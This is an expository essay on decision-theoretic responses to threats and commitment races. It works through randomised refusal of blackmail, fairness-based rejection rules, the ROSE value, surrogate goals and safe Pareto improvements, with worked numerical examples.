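In 2024, Martín Soto argued that updateless agents can clash because they start with different priors, the probabilities they assign before they observe anything. Every such agent has to decide which of its future choices should depend on what it learns. If the countess lets her answer depend on whether the baron has bound himself, she can avoid a scandal by paying when he has, but this gives him a reason to bind himself. Whether she should do this depends on what kinds of baron she expects to meet, and no rule can settle the question for every prior.

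The small game shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the baron has to decide whether to bind himself without knowing the countess's policy. She is either firm, which means that she refuses every threat, or flexible, which means that she pays a baron who has already bound himself. He thinks there is a 5% chance that she is firm, so binding himself is worth

10 × 0.95 − 100 × 0.05 = 4.5,

and he does it. The countess thinks there is a 5% chance that he will bind himself whatever her policy is. Otherwise, she expects him to predict her policy and threaten her only if she is flexible. Being firm costs her 100 × 0.05 = 5 on average, while being flexible costs 10, so she is firm. Both calculations are correct given the priors, and each player loses 100.

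The baron binds himself only if he puts the chance that the countess is firm below one in 11, and she is firm only if she puts the chance that he ignores her policy below one in 10. With more pessimistic priors, such as 15% for each, he would have left her alone.

A firm countess still refuses if she later learns that the baron has bound himself, because she chose her policy knowing that this might happen. She could have included an exception for barons who are already bound, but that would have made her flexible.

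Yudkowsky answered Soto that this misdescribes updateless agents, which have no reason to fear information. They respond to whatever they learn as their earlier self would have wanted, so new information can't lead them to abandon a good policy, and they don't need to rush to commit before they learn too much. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can learn whatever it likes. His concern was whether its choices should depend on what it learns, which it has to decide using its existing prior. Yudkowsky's answer explains why an updateless countess need not avoid reading the baron's letter, but it doesn't ensure that her policy will be compatible with his.

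One commenter suggested a compromise in which an agent is updateless about what it observes but fully updates on what it works out by reasoning. Such an agent would never have a reason to stop thinking. Soto objected that other agents might exploit it, since they could gain by committing before working out what it would do. The commenter was willing to accept some of these losses to avoid the problems caused by ignoring one's own reasoning.

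Yudkowsky expects highly intelligent agents to find some way to avoid wasteful conflict, even if nobody can yet describe it. Soto doubts that intelligence will help that much. Getting smarter helps a player beat a human at Go, but not a copy of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing a copy, because agents that get better at cooperating also get better at taking a little more than their share.

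*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) is more hopeful. It argues that nobody needs to hurry, because an agent can think for as long as it likes provided it doesn't look at the other's commitment first. Each side can then choose a demand that is likely to be compatible with the other's, and limited penalties in case it isn't.

In the author's example, two sides each claim 51% of a pie, which leaves 49% for the other. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If *x* is the percentage that each ends up with, then

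*x* = 49 − ½ × (51 − *x*), so *x* = 47.

The small overlap wastes 6% of the pie but doesn't lead to a war. Larger mistakes waste more. If each side claimed 60% under the same kind of rule, each would get only 20%.

Within days of publishing the post, the author found a flaw in it that might be fatal. Suppose an agent refuses all unfair demands except those from opponents who committed themselves before they could have known about this exception. The exception spares the agent pointless fights, and its wording seems to avoid encouraging unfair demands. But if many agents adopt it, someone who commits early and in ignorance will benefit, and the race to commit first begins again. A commenter had already suggested a different reason to expect fair outcomes, similar to the reply to threats by proxy: refusing an unfair demand discourages opponents from making themselves unable to back down in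 the first place. After finding the flaw, the author thought this explanation might be better than the one in the post, because even a simple agent may be able to anticipate part of a more complex agent's reasoning.

### Delaying commitments

If haste is the problem, agents could agree that no commitment becomes binding immediately. In one proposed protocol, a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each party announces a commitment. The commitment stays provisional for a fixed period. Before the period ends, the party submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, and reveals that decision only afterwards. The party that announced later may make its decision depend on the earlier party's.

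Imagine Alice and Bob are playing chicken, with a provisional period of one minute. Alice throws out her steering wheel one second into the game, and Bob, who hasn't noticed, throws out his a second later. Ordinarily they would crash. Under the protocol, Bob can submit the decision "if Alice keeps her commitment, I withdraw mine". Alice keeps hers, so Bob swerves. Another rule lets them use the remaining time to agree on something better, such as both stopping while Bob pays Alice a small sum and publicly admits she is braver.

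The protocol helps with accidental clashes more than with extortion. If the baron is the first to announce that he will reveal the affair unless the countess pays, she is the one who can make her decision depend on his. She can avoid the scandal by withdrawing her refusal and paying. If she refuses anyway, the protocol has not prevented the worst outcome. She does better only if she announces her refusal first, so announcing early still gives some advantage.

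The protocol's author thinks the hardest part would be getting everyone to use it, because a party in a hurry could commit itself elsewhere. A party could also tell everyone its decision and pay a trusted agent to submit it under seal, which would make the commitment believable before the period ended. Some parties might refuse to back down even when they announced second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

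Waiting to commit can also prevent good deals. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals benefit both sides only while neither knows how things will turn out. For example, two parties with equal chances of winning a fortune might both prefer a promise to share it over an all-or-nothing gamble. Once they know who has won, the winner has no selfish reason to agree. A long provisional period in which either side may withdraw would let parties abandon rash threats, but it would also let the winner abandon this kind of deal.

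## Refusing some of the time and deflecting threats

A target doesn't have to choose between always paying and always refusing. In the mechanical blackmail case, a payment earns the blackmailer $1,000 and a refusal costs her $1,000,000, so even a small chance of refusal wipes out her profit. If the target refuses 0.1% of the time, each letter earns her on average

$1,000 × 0.999 − $1,000,000 × 0.001 = −$1,

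and she does better to send nothing. If she sends a letter anyway, the target's expected loss is

$1,000 × 0.999 + $1,000,000 × 0.001 = $1,999,

whereas an agent with a never-pay policy would lose $1,000,000.

A target who refuses only occasionally depends much less on the blackmailer's accuracy. If she threatens everyone who would pay, flat refusal beats paying only when her error rate is below 0.1%. Refusing 0.1% of the time beats paying as long as she threatens such a target less than about half the time. Occasional refusal also helps against imitators. A payer who meets one natural unconditional blackmailer and one imitator loses $2,000. An occasional refuser loses $1,999 on average to the natural blackmailer and nothing to the imitator, who makes no threat, provided a refusal would cost the imitator $1,000,000 as well. Flat refusal was worthwhile only with at least 1,000 imitators.

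The target still has to refuse when the draw comes up "refuse". A CDT agent that has received the letter would ignore the draw and pay. Schwarz's objection to refusing still applies, though only to one threat in 1,000.

### When occasional refusal fails

This calculation assumes that the blackmailer knows how often the target refuses but can't predict a particular draw. Suppose the target uses an ordinary computer random number generator, which produces numbers from a starting value by a fixed rule. A blackmailer who has the program and the starting value can run it first and write only when the target will pay. She then sends a letter 99.9% of the time and is never refused. The target loses $999 on average, only $1 less than if it always paid.

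Against this blackmailer, a target that refuses a fraction *r* of the time loses (1 − *r*) × $1,000, so it should refuse every time, as FDT originally advised. Alternatively, the target could wait for the letter and then use a physical source of randomness, such as radioactive decay, which works unless the blackmailer can predict the decay too.

The target also has to refuse more often if failed threats cost the blackmailer little. Let *d* be the demand and *c* her cost when the target refuses. She loses money on average only if

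*r* > *d*/(*d* + *c*).

The table uses a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, with refusal rates rounded up.

| Blackmailer's cost when the target refuses | Refusal rate needed | Target's average loss if she threatens anyway | Error rate above which always paying is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 0.1% | $1,999 | 50% |
| $10,000 | 9.1% | $91,909 | 1.1% |
| $1,000 | 51% | $510,490 | 0.2% |
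| $100 | 91% | $910,090 | 0.11% |
| $0 | 100% | $1,000,000 | 0.1% |

If a blackmailer loses nothing when a threat fails, only refusing every time removes the profit, and the original break-even rule applies again. Someone who emails the same threat to thousands of people is close to this case.

A target that misjudges the blackmailer's costs can do worse than one that always pays. Suppose it refuses 0.1% of the time because it thinks a refusal would cost her $1,000,000, when it would cost her only $100. She makes an average of $998.90 per letter and keeps writing, while the target loses an average of $1,999 per letter instead of the $1,000 it would lose by always paying.

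A target that refuses so rarely would also struggle to prove that it refuses at all. With a 0.1% refusal rate, it has an 82% chance of paying 200 times in a row, so a blackmailer who looked only at its record could easily mistake it for one that always pays. To tell the difference, she would need to see the target's code, or a device that makes the random draw and carries out the result.

### Rejecting unfair demands

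Yudkowsky uses the same idea to answer a player who demands $6 out of $10. If an even split is fair and the other player wants to keep *k* dollars, where *k* is more than 5, Yudkowsky accepts with a probability slightly below 5/*k*. He accepts an offer of $4 about 83% of the time and an offer of $1 about 55% of the time, so a proposer who demands more than $5 always averages a little less than $5. Samin (2024), in *how to give in to threats without incentivizing them*, applies this rule to threats and commitments generally.

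A commenter suggested accepting with a probability equal to the share offered. Under this rule, an even split is again the proposer's best offer, but the target accepts $4 only 40% of the time and $1 only 10% of the time. Yudkowsky's rule also deters unfair offers, but with about as few rejections as possible.

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed an earlier version that doesn't use randomness, in which an agent accepts an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would under a fair one. Suppose Alice and Bob play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 12 if they always cooperate and 8 if they never do. Alice thinks 12 each is fair, while Bob thinks 11 for her and 13 for him is fair. Alice shouldn't accept Bob's deal, because that would reward him for his view of fairness. She can accept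 10 for herself and 11 for him, which is better for both than 8 but gives him less than the 12 he would get under the deal she thinks is fair.

In the comments, Stuart Armstrong proposed giving each player what the other considers fair for them. Alice would get 11 and Bob 12, so both do better than with 10 and 11. But Bob would then get 12 whatever he says is fair for Alice, so he could say she deserves only 9 without losing anything. In Yudkowsky's version, Bob gets less if he asks for too much, which matters if he is spiteful or careless.

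The same method works for threats once the target decides how much the other side could fairly get. In one version of chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gets 5, the driver who swerves loses 1, and both lose 100 in a crash. If a fair result would give each driver 2 on average, a target facing someone committed to going straight can swerve 97% of the time. The committed driver then averages

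5 × 0.97 − 100 × 0.03 = 1.85,

which is less than 2. For blackmail, the natural fair gain is zero, and the rule becomes the randomised refusal described above.

Fairness-based refusal has trouble with repeated offers. Suppose a proposer offers $1 out of $10 and, if the target rejects that, offers $5. The target accepts the first offer slightly less than 5/9 of the time, so the proposer averages about $7.20. The target can avoid this by rejecting every opening offer from a proposer who might raise it, and explaining this rule before it randomizes. But people sometimes raise an offer for honest reasons, such as finding that their alternative is worse than they expected. A commenter saw no way to allow for this without also rewarding people who start low on purpose.

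The two sides also need similar ideas of fairness. If the target changes its standard of fairness whenever others keep rejecting it, they can profit by being stubborn. But in a complicated negotiation with many possible standards, a target that never changes its own may lose almost as much as someone who always refuses.

Samin would refuse outright when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs. This policy can't apply to every unpleasant choice, because someone should still get out of the way of a rolling boulder, or pay a mortgage if the lender would repossess the house for its own benefit. So the target still has to tell natural unconditional blackmailers from imitators.

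### The ROSE value

These rules take a fair division as given. In 2022, Alex Appel proposed one called the ROSE value, short for "random-order surplus extraction". Under it, a player can't get a better outcome merely by acquiring ways to hurt the other. It assumes that the players know each other's options and payoffs, measure the payoffs in money, and can pay each other.

For two players, Appel imagines that one moves first and the other would respond selfishly. The first player pays the other just enough to choose the response with the largest total payoff instead, and keeps the rest of the gain. Let *S*₁ be the most that player 1 can extract in this way. For each of player 1's moves, one takes the largest total that player 2's response could produce and subtracts the most that player 2 could get by responding selfishly. *S*₁ is the highest result, and *S*₂ is the same for player 2. If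 *M* is the largest total they could achieve together, then

Player 1 gets ½*M* + ½(*S*₁ − *S*₂),

Player 2 gets ½*M* + ½(*S*₂ − *S*₁).

Suppose for now that the vandal could wreck a $20,000 car at no cost to himself, but would get no pleasure from it. Wrecking the car would lower the total by $20,000, but it would also lower the most that the owner can get by the same amount, so the ROSE value gives both of them zero and the owner pays nothing. The owner would pay $10,000 under an older solution, the CoCo value, which splits the gain from avoiding a fight in which each player tries to maximise their own payoff minus the other's.

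If the vandal would get $50 worth of pleasure from wrecking the car, the ROSE payment is $50. He is then offering a trade, by the working definition.

Appel proved that each player gets at least what they could guarantee on their own, and that costless ways of destroying others' payoffs don't change the outcome. The second result covers only destruction that doesn't depend on the target's response. Suppose the vandal can bind himself to wreck the car unless the owner hands over $1,000, and the formula counts this as one of his moves. He then gets $1,000 if he goes first and nothing if she does, which averages to $500. If he demands $20,000, he gets $10,000, as much as under the CoCo value.

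Appel acknowledges that conditional threats still benefit those who make them, which is a serious gap because most blackmail is conditional. Appel later described a candidate solution that provably avoids the problem but needed much more work. The ROSE value also doesn't specify what the owner should do if the vandal rejects the division.

### Giving threats a harmless target

A target can also change what it loses if it refuses and the threat is carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed this in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann first published the idea and named it a "surrogate goal" in 2017. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines that Alice fears death threats and makes herself care intensely about preventing a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob then threatens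 to create the sphere unless she pays him. If she refuses, he creates the sphere, but she stays alive.

Suppose the vandal demands $1,000 from the car's owner, and wrecking the car would cost him $2,000 in expected punishment. The owner pays 95% of the time and refuses the other 5% because she thinks he is bluffing. She now makes herself dislike his burning $1,900 of his own money as much as she dislikes losing her car. The table counts only what she originally cared about.

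| | He threatens the car | He threatens to burn his money |
|---|---|---|
| She pays (95%) | She loses $1,000, he gains $1,000 | She loses $1,000, he gains $1,000 |
| She doesn't pay (5%) | She loses $20,000, he loses $2,000 | She loses nothing, he loses $1,900 |
| Average | She loses $1,950, he gains $850 | She loses $950, he gains $855 |

He prefers to threaten his money because a failed threat costs him $100 less, and she is $1,000 better off. The threat still works as often as before, so the surrogate goal doesn't deter him.

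In *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) study people who give new instructions to representatives who will play a game for them. The new instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave everyone at least as well off, however the representatives would have played the original game, and could leave someone better off. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) explains that this relies on the assumption that players treat games with the same structure in the same way.

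*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9. If one dares and the other swerves, they get 5 and 1 respectively, and if both swerve, each gets 3. The players first commit to a rule that turns tokens labelled "dare" and "swerve" into moves and payments, changing each payoff *v* to 0.5*v* + 2.5. They then choose tokens instead of moves. Two dares now give −2 each, a dare and a swerve give 5 and 3, and two swerves give 4 each. Since every payoff changes by the same formula, neither player has a reason to choose differently. No result is worse for either player, so they don't have to agree on who would have won.

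### When the deflection fails

The vandal has to believe that the owner really minds the burning, or he will threaten the car instead. Baumann notes that the owner should announce the change before making it, because afterwards she has a reason to hide her new weakness. If the target is software, the threatener might be able to check what it minds by simulating it. In experiments with language-model agents, fine-tuning and extra supporting code produced the intended response to threats of burning money more precisely than simple prompting did.

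Threatening the surrogate also has to be about as attractive as threatening the original. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) examines the case where only the threatener knows what carrying out each threat would cost him. Suppose a second vandal has a good disguise, so wrecking the car would cost him only $500. He would rather wreck it than burn $1,900. The owner could instead mind the burning of $450 just as much, but failed threats would then cost the first vandal much less, which would encourage him to make more of them.

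A vandal might also threaten both to damage the car and to burn his money. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate with no upper limit, so that someone who wants to make a bigger threat can threaten to burn more money and leave the car alone. The surrogate should also rarely come up in ordinary life. A goal that applies only when there is a threat would help, but the owner would then need a reliable way to recognise threats.

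The owner must not refuse more often just because less is at stake. Suppose she refuses half the threats to burn money but still pays 95% of the time when he threatens the car. Threatening to burn his money then loses the vandal $450 on average, so he goes back to threatening the car. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions meant to prevent such hard bargaining. An agent should make the same demands as it would if the other party didn't take part in the safe Pareto improvement, and perhaps also the same demands as if it had known in advance that the other party wouldn't. An agent meets only the first condition if it demands 60% of a pie whether or not the other party takes part, but would have demanded only 50% had it known they wouldn't.

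A party may decline to join a scheme even if it would make everyone better off. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that make their usual demands but propose a less wasteful outcome if those demands clash. For example, if one AI demands half of a resource and another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device, they could agree to fight over the resource without the device. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none ends up worse off than if it had conceded everything. One assumption is that an agent doesn't expect those who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds that the agents must be able to check how each other's programs would have responded to different commitments.

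Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which the agenda calls a "justification gap". Showing that a surrogate goal improves on someone's default behaviour doesn't show that it is the best option. The owner who usually pays does better with a surrogate goal, but against a selective blackmailer she would do even better by refusing to pay.

But she can do both if she refuses threats to the surrogate just as she refuses threats to the car. In mechanical blackmail with an error rate of 0.09%, refusers lose an average of $900 each to mistaken threats. If all those threats were aimed at a surrogate, refusers would lose nothing they originally cared about. This is probably the best use of a surrogate goal for an FDT agent, because it reduces the harm from the blackmailer's mistakes without encouraging more threats. A surrogate goal doesn't help against someone who wants to cause the original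 harm for its own sake.

If Alice changes her goals so that she really hates the platinum sphere, she then has a reason to protect that goal with another surrogate goal, or to drop it so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann suggests that she could also make herself value keeping her new goals. A UDT agent can avoid the problem by adopting a policy of responding to certain surrogate threats as if it had the extra goal.

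### An agent that values defiance

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz proposes a CDT agent with a vengeful streak or a strong sense of pride. This agent refuses blackmail because it prefers the effects of refusing. Schwarz points to work by the philosophers Brian Skyrms and Simon Blackburn on how concern for others and similar motives can help people who have them.

If an agent's pride makes defying a blackmailer worth *v* dollars to it, the agent refuses when *v* is greater than the harm minus the demand. In mechanical blackmail, *v* must be more than $999,000. An agent whose pride is worth $999,500 refuses a demand for $1,000 but pays one for $400, so a blackmailer who knows this can ask for less.

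A proud CDT agent has an advantage in Retro Blackmail. The researcher already has a copy of the agent's code, and an ordinary CDT agent sees no point in trying to influence that copy. If the builder made the agent proud from the start, the copy is proud too, and the researcher can see that the virus would earn nothing. The proud agent doesn't need to believe that its choice affects the copy.

Baumann warns that threateners may punish people for adopting goals that make threats less profitable, to discourage others from doing the same. They would target something the person already cares about. Threateners don't have this reason to punish someone whose surrogate goal leaves threats equally profitable, so Baumann suggests adopting such a goal before trying more hostile defences.

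### What the blackmailer has to know

Each of these approaches depends on what the blackmailer believes about the target. The last column of the table shows what happens if she knows nothing about the target and sends the mechanical blackmail letter anyway.

| Target's approach | What she must believe for it to work | Target's average loss if she knows nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse 0.1% of the time | The target will keep to this rate, and she can't foresee the draw | $1,999 |
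| Reject unfair demands with rising probability | The same, and she must know how the target responds to each demand | $1,999, if a fair gain for her is zero |
| Adopt a surrogate goal but otherwise pay | The target minds the surrogate harm as much as the real one | $1,000 |
| Value defiance | The target's pride outweighs the harm minus the demand | $1,000,000 |

Using the ROSE value requires more knowledge than any of these, because both sides must know each other's options and payoffs. They must also accept the same way of dividing the gains.

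The target doesn't always benefit when the blackmailer predicts better. A blackmailer who can foresee everything defeats randomised refusal, but she can also see that a proud agent will refuse and that a surrogate goal is real. A cruder blackmailer may know that people sometimes refuse, but not who will. That is enough for randomised refusal to work if everyone she might threaten uses it.

Combining flat refusal with a surrogate goal protects a target from some of the blackmailer's mistakes about it. If she believes the target has the surrogate goal but wrongly expects it to pay, she carries out a threat that destroys nothing the target originally valued. But if she wrongly expects payment and has never heard of the surrogate goal, she publishes the secret and the target loses $1,000,000.
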